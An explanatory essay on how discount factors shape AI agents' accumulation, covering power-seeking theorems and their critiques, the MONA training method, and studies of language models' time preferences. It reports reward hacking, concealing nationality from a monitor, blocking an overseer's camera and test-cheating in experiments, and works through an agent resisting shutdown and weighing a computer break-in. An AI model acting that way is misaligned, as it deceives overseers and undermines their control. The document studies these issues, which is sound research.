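Suppose an agent can buy units that cost 1 each. The first adds 1 to reward at every later step, the second adds 1/2, the third 1/3, and so on. The agent keeps buying as long as the next unit is worth at least its cost.

| γ | Steps that hold half the weight | 1/(1 − γ) | Units bought |
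|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 10 | 9 |
| 0.95 | 13.5 | 20 | 19 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 100 | 99 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 1,000 | 999 |

The agent's stock grows almost in proportion to its horizon, so raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies the stock by about ten. The effect is weaker if the usefulness of each additional unit falls off faster. If successive units add 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, the same change in γ raises the stock only from 9 to 31.

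### Low γ, a fixed end date and present bias

An agent with a low γ turns down the resource and, like the impatient person with a low δ, never planned to buy it.

An agent can also be short-sighted because its task ends at a fixed time. Many agents work in episodes, which are runs of limited length, and add up their reward over each episode, often without discounting. If H steps remain after this one, the resource adds 0.1 × H in total, so the agent buys it if H is above 10. The agent invests early in a long episode and stops when ten steps remain, as it planned from the start. Someone who watched only the last ten steps could mistake it for an agent with a low γ.

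Present bias causes a different problem by making an agent put off a worthwhile purchase. Suppose β is 0.5 and δ is 0.99. The resource's later gains are worth 0.5 × 9.9 = 4.95 to the agent, so buying now at a cost of 1 has a net value of 3.95. If it buys at the next step instead, β discounts the cost as well as the gains, and the net value is 0.5 × 0.99 × (9.9 − 1), or 4.41. The agent therefore waits. If it is naive, it never buys, like the worker who kept putting off her pension forms. If it is sophisticated, it accepts a delay of at most 11 steps.

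The next table shows the most that each of four agents would pay for the resource. In one column the offer expires immediately, and in the other it stays open, so the agent can buy later at the same price.

| Agent | Now or never | Offer stays open |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.99 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| γ = 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| No discounting, 20 steps left | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| β = 0.5, δ = 0.99, naive | 4.95 | 0.098 |

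Only the present-biased agent will give up less reward to invest when it can wait. If it waits one step, it avoids giving up c now, but it expects to give up c at the next step and loses another 0.1 of reward. It values that combined loss at 0.495 × (c + 0.1), so it invests at once only if c is below 0.098. An exponential agent with γ = 0.495, which is β times δ, would have the same limit. The option to wait therefore makes a fairly patient agent invest as little as an extremely impatient one. An experimenter could look for this effect in a real AI agent by comparing offers it can postpone with offers it can't.

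If the resource added 0.2 per step instead of 0.1, an agent with a γ of 0.85 would switch to buying it. The naive agent, like the naive worker, would keep postponing the purchase unless the resource added more than 1.02 per step.

### Looking a fixed number of steps ahead

Some agents plan a fixed number of steps ahead, so their planning window moves forward as they act. Chess programs often do this because a full search would take far too long. Hutter shows that such a window can make an agent change its plan even without the present-bias factor β.

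Suppose an agent has 120 units to spend, logarithmic utility and no discounting, and always plans over three steps, including the current one. At the first step it plans to spend 40, 40 and 40. At the second it has 80 left and again plans over three steps, so it spends 26.7 instead of the planned 40. At the third it spends 17.8. It keeps saving more than it planned, the opposite of the present-biased household that planned to spend 30 in February and spent 40.

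The agent still spends too early if it will run for a long time. Over twelve steps, it could have spent 10 at each step, but it spends 40 at the first. It spends a third of what it has at every step, exactly as an exponential agent with γ at two thirds does. The only difference is that the exponential agent plans this from the start.

A moving window can also stop an agent from ever using what it has. In an example of Hutter's, an agent can collect a reward only once, and the reward grows with time: 0.5 at step 2, 0.67 at step 3, 0.75 at step 4, and so on, rising toward 1 without reaching it. An agent that considers only the current step and the next never collects, because the reward is always larger at the next step. An agent that discounts exponentially with γ at 0.9 would collect at step 4.

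The same thing can happen to an agent with no horizon. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, imagines an agent whose holiday grows as the square of the days it works, so 10 days of work earn 100 days of holiday and 20 earn 400. Only holidays bring reward. If the agent has 110 days, it works for 10 and rests for 100. If it has no end date and doesn't discount, more work always brings a longer holiday, so it works forever and gets nothing. Any γ below 1 prevents this, because a reward the agent postpones forever is worth nothing to it today. Hutter was unsure whether the choice of horizon would prove a minor detail or a central problem for AI planning.

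An agent's horizon can also lengthen over time without the agent breaking its plans, provided that each weight is tied to a date rather than a delay. In one scheme that Hutter describes, reward at step k has a weight of 1/(k(k + 1)) no matter when the agent considers it. Half of the remaining weight then always lies within the next k steps, so the agent looks further ahead as it gets older. If offered the resource that costs 1 and adds 0.1, it refuses outright for the first ten steps, then prefers to wait longer, and buys at about step 20, as it planned at the start.

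### What theorems about power assume about γ

Some AI researchers argue that agents with very different goals would all seek resources and resist shutdown, because both help with almost any goal. This idea, which philosophers call instrumental convergence, implies that AI agents would accumulate heavily. The best-known attempt to prove something like it depends on the discount factor, γ.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, model an agent that moves between a finite number of states, each with its own reward. They define the POWER of a state s as

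POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V(s, γ) − R(s)].

R(s) is the reward in state s, V(s, γ) is the highest total discounted reward the agent can get starting from s, and E is the average over many possible reward functions. Subtracting R(s) excludes the reward for already being in s, and the fraction in front converts the total into an average per step. An agent has high POWER in a state if it could do well from there under a wide range of goals.

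For instance, suppose every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. If the agent enters a shutdown state it can never leave, it gets the same reward forever. That reward is 0.5 on average, so the agent's POWER is 0.5 whatever γ is. If the agent can choose between two states and stay in the better one, its POWER is 0.67, the average of the higher of two draws. With ten states to choose from, its POWER is 0.91.

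But suppose the agent must pass through twenty other states to reach the ten, as it might if it had to gather resources first. The table compares this case with having the two choices at once.

| γ | Two choices at once | Ten choices after twenty steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Close to 1 | 0.67 | 0.91 |

The longer route gives more POWER only if γ is above 0.956. If it took 200 steps, γ would have to be above 0.995.

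Turner and colleagues do prove some results for every γ. If the paths open to an agent in one state include a copy of all the useful paths open to it in another, then the state with more options has at least as much POWER under "most" reward functions. "Most" here means that if you take any reward function and shuffle which states get which rewards, at least as many of the shuffled versions give the state with more options greater POWER as give it less. A similar result holds for which action is best. But the copied paths must match step by step, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that few environments have such exact symmetry. The results don't cover the example above, because its ten choices come twenty steps too late to match.

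Turner and colleagues' results for γ = 1 apply much more widely. At that value the agent cares only about its average reward in the very long run, so delays do not matter. It tends to go where it can choose from the largest number of lasting outcomes. When a ghost catches Pac-Man, the game freezes in a single state, whereas by staying alive he can reach thousands of others. For most reward functions, the best policy is therefore to avoid the ghosts, even if the reward has nothing to do with the usual score. Their general result about avoiding shutdown is also for γ = 1. At γ = 0, the agent considers only the next state's reward. If every state's reward is drawn at random in the same way, the agent is no more likely to choose an action that leaves it many options than one that leaves it few.

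The results for γ = 1 carry over only in part to agents that discount. POWER changes smoothly with γ, so an action that brings strictly more POWER at γ = 1 also does so when γ is close enough to 1. How close depends on the environment, as the two routes of 20 and 200 steps illustrate. Turner and colleagues leave open whether such an action is also usually best. They give an example in which it is not, even at γ = 1. One route brings POWER of 0.75 and another 0.67, but the second is best for two thirds of goals because the first is a detour for those goals.

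*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2021) conjectures, but does not prove, that agents accumulate resources when the discount factor γ is close to 1. Turner's 2022 thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, adds results on how incentives carry over from one discount rate to another and extends the theory to agents that do not choose optimally.

### From avoiding shutdown to gathering resources

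Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that this conjecture has too little support. People worry that AI agents will take resources on a scale that disempowers humanity, but the theorems concern whether agents keep their options open and avoid shutdown. Thorstad objects that avoiding shutdown matters mostly at a later stage of the argument, because it would explain why people could not easily stop an agent that was already trying to take over, but not why an agent would try.

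The resource example shows that an agent can have reason to resist shutdown without having reason to acquire a resource. Suppose an agent with γ at 0.8 earns 1 unit of reward per step and its operators are about to switch it off. Continuing to run is worth 0.8/0.2 = 4 units to the agent, so it would give up almost 4 units to prevent the shutdown. But it would not give up 1 unit for the resource, which is worth only 0.4. The resource would be worth more if it also protected the agent from shutdown. The theorems don't establish whether resources do that, which depends on the agent's surroundings.

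Thorstad considers two ways of filling the gap. One is that an agent needs resources to keep its options open and to stop people from closing them off. He replies, following the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, that disempowering people might also close off options, since the agent would have fewer others to interact with. He adds that an agent may value its options without being willing to protect them by any means. Thorstad finds money useful, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

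The other argument is that agents will seek POWER, which in this technical sense means only the ability to do well at one's goals, and that resources are a form of it. An agent that wants to save the whales also does better with more POWER, and the definition doesn't imply that it must take anything from people.

Thorstad also objects to counting shuffled reward functions. Suppose engineers replace the single shutdown state with what he calls Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent can only count sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there. If agents would go, engineers could easily neutralise them. If they would not, because counting one sheep is much like counting another, then the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will do, which also undermines the argument about shutdown.

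He adds that the shuffled versions of an agent's values reveal little about the agent. Somebody who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 would rob her if the two numbers were swapped, but this does not make that person likely to rob her. An agent gets its values from training, not from shuffling. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this objection, noting that some shuffled versions may be more likely than others, that designers try to specify good rewards, and that the paper's results do not prove that a superintelligent agent would seek power.

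These objections are convincing against predicting what a real agent will do by counting reward functions, but they don't show that agents will leave resources alone. The agent with γ at 0.99 bought the resource because its return outweighed its cost, which doesn't depend on a count of other possible goals.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends a weaker version of instrumental convergence. Tarsney notes that the earlier theorems assume an agent that maximises a discounted sum of separate rewards. His own agents care only about final outcomes, so the discount factor γ plays no part. He concludes that the idea that power helps with most goals has some truth but may predict little, because it is often impossible to tell which option would give an agent more power without knowing its goals. For example, an agent choosing between a warehouse of fuel and a warehouse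 of steel gains abilities either way, and which are greater depends on what it wants to do. Tarsney argues that the idea predicts more when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

### Where the comparison with households breaks down

A household's discount factor usually refers to a year or a quarter, but an agent's step may last only seconds. With γ at 0.99, the effective horizon is 100 seconds if each step lasts a second, and just over three months if each step lasts a day. In both cases the agent is less patient than a household with a yearly δ of 0.96, even though its discount factor is higher. A one-year horizon with one-second steps would require a γ of about 0.99999997. A value of β also means little without the length of its period, for both agents and households.

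Households also overspend because spending is enjoyable in itself. An agent that gets reward only for finishing a task has no such reason to use up its money or computing time early. If it is short-sighted, it is more likely to neglect investments that reduce its immediate reward. It may also lack the household's main reason for keeping reserve savings, because an agent that maximises expected reward gains nothing from spreading its reward evenly over time. It would keep a reserve only if running out could make it fail.

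The discount factor in the formula is also a setting in the training method, but the trained agent may not discount the future by that factor.

A low γ discourages slow accumulation, such as building a pension, but it does much less to discourage acquiring resources that bring reward quickly. Even a very impatient agent, with γ at 0.5, would give up 1 unit of reward now for anything that added more than 1 at each later step, though it would refuse the resource that adds 0.1 per step. It could also be drawn to a single reward that arrives soon. If breaking into another computer meant losing 1 unit of reward now and gaining 3 at the next step, the agent would value that gain at 1.5 now, so the break-in would have a net value of 0.5.

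## Do AI systems trained on short tasks turn out impatient?

Training a system with a low discount factor (γ), or only on short tasks, does not necessarily make it impatient. During training, γ determines how much credit an action gets for later rewards, which influences what the system learns to do. But a finished language model does not use γ when it makes a choice. How it weighs sooner against later outcomes depends on everything it has learned, including from text unrelated to rewards.

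### What training rewards and what a system learns

Suppose a chess coach marks each of a pupil's moves as soon as she makes it, and the pupil cares only about her next mark. If the coach gives high marks for capturing pieces, she will learn to capture whatever she can. If the coach instead gives high marks for moves that pay off twenty moves later, she will learn to play as if she planned ahead, even though she still cares only about her next mark.

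Developers first train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to predict the next word, or part of a word, in an enormous amount of text. This is about as short as a task can be, yet the models write coherent paragraphs. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) use this example in *MONA* to show that short-sighted training can produce longer-range behaviour. Both patient and impatient people wrote the training text, so a model can probably answer like either, depending on the question.

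Developers then usually refine the model with reinforcement learning. In most published methods, the model gets one reward for a finished answer and developers do not discount it (γ = 1), though the leading laboratories disclose little about their current settings. The length of the episode then sets the limit, because nothing that happens afterwards adds to the reward. A system that learned to maximise this reward exactly would behave like the agent with a fixed end date, which invests early and stops when too few steps remain.

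Laboratories have also moved to longer tasks, a trend that Farquhar and colleagues described in early 2025. Training on a long task rewards investments that bring benefits before the task ends, such as writing a tool that speeds up later work, but not those that bring benefits only afterward. A system might still learn a general habit of investing and continue when there is no time left to benefit, or it might learn to stop in time. Either habit can earn high rewards in training if the wasted investment at the end is small.

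METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, reports a "time horizon" for each model. This is the length of task that the model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. The time horizon measures ability, which is easy to confuse with patience. A model that can do a ten-hour job might still prefer $100 today to $120 next month.

### Short-sighted training on purpose

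MONA is a training method that deliberately makes agents short-sighted to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through a series of actions that its designers would not want. The early actions in such a series bring rewards only later, so training doesn't reinforce them if later rewards don't count. Farquhar and colleagues therefore train each action only on the reward for that step, which is the same as setting γ to 0.

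With γ at 0, an agent would refuse the resource from the previous section, which reduces reward by 1 unit now and adds 0.1 at every later step. To keep the agent useful, MONA adds an immediate reward for actions that an overseer expects to help later. If the overseer's approval of acquiring the resource adds 3 units of reward, the agent gains a net 2 units immediately and acquires it. The agent therefore accumulates whatever the overseer considers worthwhile, even though its training ignores later rewards.

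Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards for both. In one, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming task and then a program to pass them. It got one reward for correct tests and another for the share of tests its program passed. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but far too easy, such as tests that all had the same answer. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on separate, more thorough tests. Under MONA, the model got no extra reward at the first step for writing easy tests. It earned a lower measured reward but wrote better programs.

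In the loan setting, the same model rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant based only on the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. In the invented data, nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly, while cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Under MONA, it scored about as well as it could without using nationality, and changing the nationality on an application did not affect its results.

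The third setting was a simple grid in which an agent got 1 point for each block it pushed into a hole and lost 0.01 for every step. The game ended when a camera detected a block going into the hole. An agent that first blocked the camera's view with one block could get both blocks into the hole and score twice. For an agent that counts rewards over the whole game, the second point is worth a detour of up to 100 steps, and agents with a long planning horizon did learn to block the camera. The fully short-sighted agent pushed in one block, as intended. When the overseer's judgement was less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well, but Farquhar and colleagues still found a horizon at which it performed well without blocking the camera.

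Short-sighted training, which counts only the reward for the current step, failed when approval depended on later results. In one version of the loan setting, a fixed copy of the model made a decision from each rewritten application, and approval depended on how that decision turned out. The model again learned to hide nationality in its text. An agent's γ of 0 is therefore not enough to predict how far ahead its behaviour reaches.

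These experiments measured cheating and task performance, and the language models took only two steps per episode. They don't show whether a model trained this way would also take a smaller sum sooner, or neglect its savings, in an unrelated situation. Farquhar and colleagues add that MONA removes only the incentive that reinforcement learning gives for long schemes. A model may still pursue one because of a character developers gave it in other ways.

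### Asking language models about money

Researchers have mostly measured patience in language models by asking them questions designed for people, such as whether they would choose $920 now or $1,000 in a month. Even people's answers may not reliably show how they discount utility, and a language model never receives the money.

*LLM economicus?* (Ross, Kim and Lo, 2024) put questions like this to nine models. Each question offered a choice between an immediate payment of $0 to $1,000 and a payment of $1,000 between one month and 50 years later. Six models failed a basic test of competence. The three that passed (GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro) all discounted the future more steeply than people in a 1991 study. These models are now several generations old, so the finding is mostly of historical interest.

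Four of the six models sometimes preferred $0 now to a positive sum later. Even a very impatient agent would rather have the later sum than nothing, so these models had evidently misunderstood the choice. If Ross and colleagues had simply fitted a discount rate to the answers, they would have recorded the confusion as extreme impatience.

In 2025, other researchers offered GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from the previous year, a choice between $1,000 now and $500 to $30,000 after one to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the later sum that the model treated as equal to $1,000 now. A hyperbola fitted these estimates closely, but an exponential curve fitted them poorly. Across the models they tested, hyperbolas fitted better as the models got larger, though the main analysis left out models whose answers did not form a consistent curve.

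### A hyperbola without a reversal

GPT-4o's discounting looks hyperbolic, as people's often does, but this doesn't establish that it shares their present bias. Every question offered $1,000 now as one of the options, so GPT-4o never had to choose between two future dates. It also never faced the same choice again once the earlier date had arrived.

An agent that never changes its mind can produce almost the same curve if it doubts that the later payment will arrive. Suppose an agent does not discount at all but thinks there is a risk that a promised sum will not be paid. It knows that this risk is the same every year, and considers 10 percent and 50 percent equally likely. It weights a payment by the chance of getting it. The table compares these weights with a hyperbola and an exponential curve that match them at one year.

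| Delay in years | Agent's weight | Hyperbola | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.03 |

The hyperbola fits well, but this agent keeps to its plans. Today it values a payment in year 6 at 0.88 times an equal payment in year 5. If five years pass and the promise still stands, the agent has good reason to think the risk is the lower one. It then puts the chance that the promise lasts another year at 0.88, so it makes the choice it had planned. A present-biased person would have become more impatient by then.

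A better test adds a choice between two distant dates. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) gives a model the same choice twice, once with the smaller reward available now and once with both rewards far in the future. The answers count as hyperbolic discounting only if the model switches to the larger reward when both are distant. *CogBench* (2024), a collection of psychology experiments adapted for language models, also includes choices between two future dates, such as $500 in 12 months or $600 in 24.

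As with people, though, two answers given on the same day do not prove that the model would break its plan. In a stricter test, an agent would write down its plan, and researchers would keep the record and offer it the choice again when the earlier date arrived.

### Answers that change with the conversation

More recent models can look more patient than people. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) used the Kirby questionnaire, a set of 27 choices between a smaller sum today and a larger one later. The answers give a value for k, the daily rate in a hyperbolic discounting model, and a lower k means more patience. The models they tested, including small Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, had a k below 0.005, three to eight times lower than the figure of about 0.013 for human participants.

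With k at 0.013, $100 in a year is worth $17 today. With k at a third to an eighth of that, it is worth $39 to $63. Even the most patient of these models would need a return of about 60 percent to wait a year, so the models are patient only compared with people who answer the same questionnaire. The two studies used different questions, models and human participants, so the contrast with the 2024 finding is not evidence of a trend.

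Every Kirby question includes money today, so k cannot separate present bias from ordinary impatience. The value of k also depends on how researchers ask the questions. When Rios-Sialer and colleagues had the models reason step by step before answering, the smaller Qwen3 model became more impatient and the larger one more patient. They also multiplied the smaller model's odds of favouring long-term answers by about 3.4, without retraining it, by adding a particular pattern of numbers to its internal activity.

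Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave the same questionnaire to seven current models, four American (OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5) and three Chinese (Kimi K3, Qwen3.7-Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro). Telling a model that it was under pressure raised k 2.8-fold in a new conversation. The same sentence raised k 12.6-fold when the model had already answered the questions once. If a model started with a k of 0.002, for example, a 2.8-fold increase would reduce the value of $100 in a year from $58 to $33, and a 12.6-fold increase would reduce it to $10.

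Ozer and Nti conclude that the models were responding to cues in the conversation and did not have a stable level of patience. The follow-up asked for the model's "honest responses" to the same questions, which could easily suggest that the first answers were wrong. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) also found that wording matters. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini, chose later rewards when the prompt encouraged them to think about the future.

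A model can choose a later reward for reasons other than patience. Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered models $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum in ten years, with a deadline for receiving the money. When the deadline was between one and five years away, only the six-month option could meet it. The smaller Qwen3 model still chose the ten-year option about half the time, depending largely on the order of the options. Of the 30 models tested, only leading commercial ones such as GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Claude models chose correctly at least 95 percent of the time.

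A model's answers to a questionnaire can also differ from its behavior as an agent. GPT-5.6 Sol never chose the improper shortcut in Ozer and Nti's hypothetical dilemmas about work. Ozer and Nti then gave five of the models programming tasks in which one test contradicted the written instructions, so an agent could pass every test only by cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86 percent of its attempts, while the two Claude models never did.

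This result is about shortcuts, which may have had little to do with impatience. When Ozer and Nti added a sentence saying that the written instructions took priority over the tests, all the cheating stopped, so conflicting goals were probably a large part of the cause. Even so, the result is a good reason not to predict how an agent will manage its resources from its answers about money.

None of these studies trained one version of a model on short tasks and another on long ones and then compared their choices, so they cannot show whether training on short tasks makes a model impatient. But a k that rises more than tenfold after one sentence is hard to explain as a fixed discount rate left over from training.

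### Saving advice from GPT-5.2

Many people now ask chatbots how much they should save. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) simulated what would happen to people who followed such advice all their lives. They first had 1,000 American adults describe their finances and write requests for advice on spending and investing. The simulation then followed 1,000 people who start at 22 with no wealth, retire at 65, and face realistic risks to their jobs and investments. Each year, every simulated person sent OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a request written by one of the real adults in a similar position, with any figures updated to match the simulation. A second model turned the advice into dollar amounts.

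In one case, a 26-year-old with an income of $62,223 after tax asked how to go out more and enjoy life without sacrificing savings. GPT-5.2 recommended an emergency fund, automatic investments of 15 to 25 percent of pay before tax, and a separate account for fun. The second model converted this advice into $44,378 of spending and $17,845 of saving, or 29 percent of income after tax.

Almost everyone who followed the advice had a cushion of more than $10,000 by age 30, and typically had over $1 million by retirement. Among the real people in the survey, more than 20 percent of every age group had less than $10,000. GPT-5.2 often brought up a cushion without being asked. About 84 percent of its answers mentioned ready cash or emergency savings, while 6 percent of the requests did.

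Choukhmane and colleagues then estimated the preferences that would lead a household that discounts exponentially to save and invest this way. Their estimate of δ was 1.034 a year, which means the household cares more about next year's utility than about this year's. The last column of the table shows what each estimate implies for utility 30 years away.

| Model and type of request | δ | σ | Weight on utility 30 years away |
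|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, survey requests | 1.034 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.2, detailed request by researchers | 0.990 | 4.7 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, survey requests | 1.054 | 5.1 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, survey requests | 1.032 | 5.3 | 2.6 |

The estimate is better understood as a description of how much GPT-5.2 advises people to save, since hardly anyone would claim to care almost three times as much about utility in 30 years as about utility today. Choukhmane and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.2 may set a high target because people tend to save less than they are told to. The model also relies on rules of thumb, and 31 percent of its recommended saving rates were multiples of 10 percent. A rule such as saving 20 percent of pay builds up large savings over 43 years, whether or not anyone has weighed the future against the present. When the researchers supplied full financial details and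 asked for professional life-cycle planning, GPT-5.2 relied less on such rules and δ fell to 0.990.

An economist who saw only what people spent after losing a job would take the same advice as a sign of impatience. The simulated people's income fell by about half, and GPT-5.2 recommended cutting spending by a similar proportion, as a present-biased household with no cash would have to do. But these people had ample savings, and a household that discounts exponentially would hardly have cut its spending at all in their position.

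Choukhmane and colleagues could not have detected present bias, because their household model has a δ and a σ but no β, the parameter that represents it. Each year's request also started a new conversation, so GPT-5.2 had no earlier plan to break. Researchers could test the advice for present bias by asking each year how much to save that year and the next, and checking whether the model keeps recommending higher saving for the next year.

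Patient advice is weak evidence about what a model would do with its own resources. GPT-5.2 gives up nothing when a user saves, and even a financial adviser with large credit card debts can sincerely recommend a pension. In the 2024 experiments by Ross and colleagues, GPT-4's answers about gambles changed differently when it played an older person than when it advised one.

Good advice may not help a present-biased user much either. In the simulation, people follow the advice every year, but a naive user might agree with all of it and plan to start next month.

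### Running a simulated business

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had language models manage the resources of a simulated vending machine business over a long period, with the aim of building up as much wealth as possible. Some runs went very well, but all the models had trouble staying on course. Even the most capable one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, failed completely in some runs.

The breakdowns typically began when a model made a mistake about the state of its business, for instance about when an order had arrived. It then pursued something irrelevant, repeated itself or abandoned the job. The models usually stopped making progress well after their memory had filled up, so Backlund and Petersson do not think a full memory directly caused the breakdowns.

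These failures look like a lack of skill rather than impatience. An impatient agent could understand its business and still turn down bulk purchases that save money later. It should also do so in every run, but the results varied widely between runs of the same model. Like Kaplowitz's learning households, an agent can end up with too little because it misjudges its situation. The models in this experiment are now old, and current ones may fail less often or for other reasons.

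Short training tasks could still be part of the cause. A model trained mostly on short tasks has had little practice at keeping track of orders for months or recovering from an early mistake. It could therefore accumulate too little even if it does not discount the future at all. *Vending-Bench* compares finished models, not ways of training them, so it cannot test this idea.

Researchers have since built simulations of larger businesses. *AutoVend* (2026) lists several, including a supermarket, an online shop that sells across borders and a group of online stores that share a warehouse. A second version of *Vending-Bench* runs for a simulated year. Most of these tests mainly measure how much money an agent ends up with. *AutoVend* points out that this reveals little about why the agent did well or badly.

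Asking agents for forecasts would help separate impatience from poor skill. Suppose a supplier offers a deal that costs $100 now and saves $10 a week for the next 20 weeks. An agent that expects to save only $4 a week, or $80 in total, will refuse however patient it is. If an agent with plenty of cash correctly forecasts $10 a week and still refuses, it must be discounting by more than 7 percent a week or giving extra weight to the present. Researchers could distinguish between these by letting the agent accept the same deal in any later week and checking whether it repeatedly plans to accept and then puts it off.
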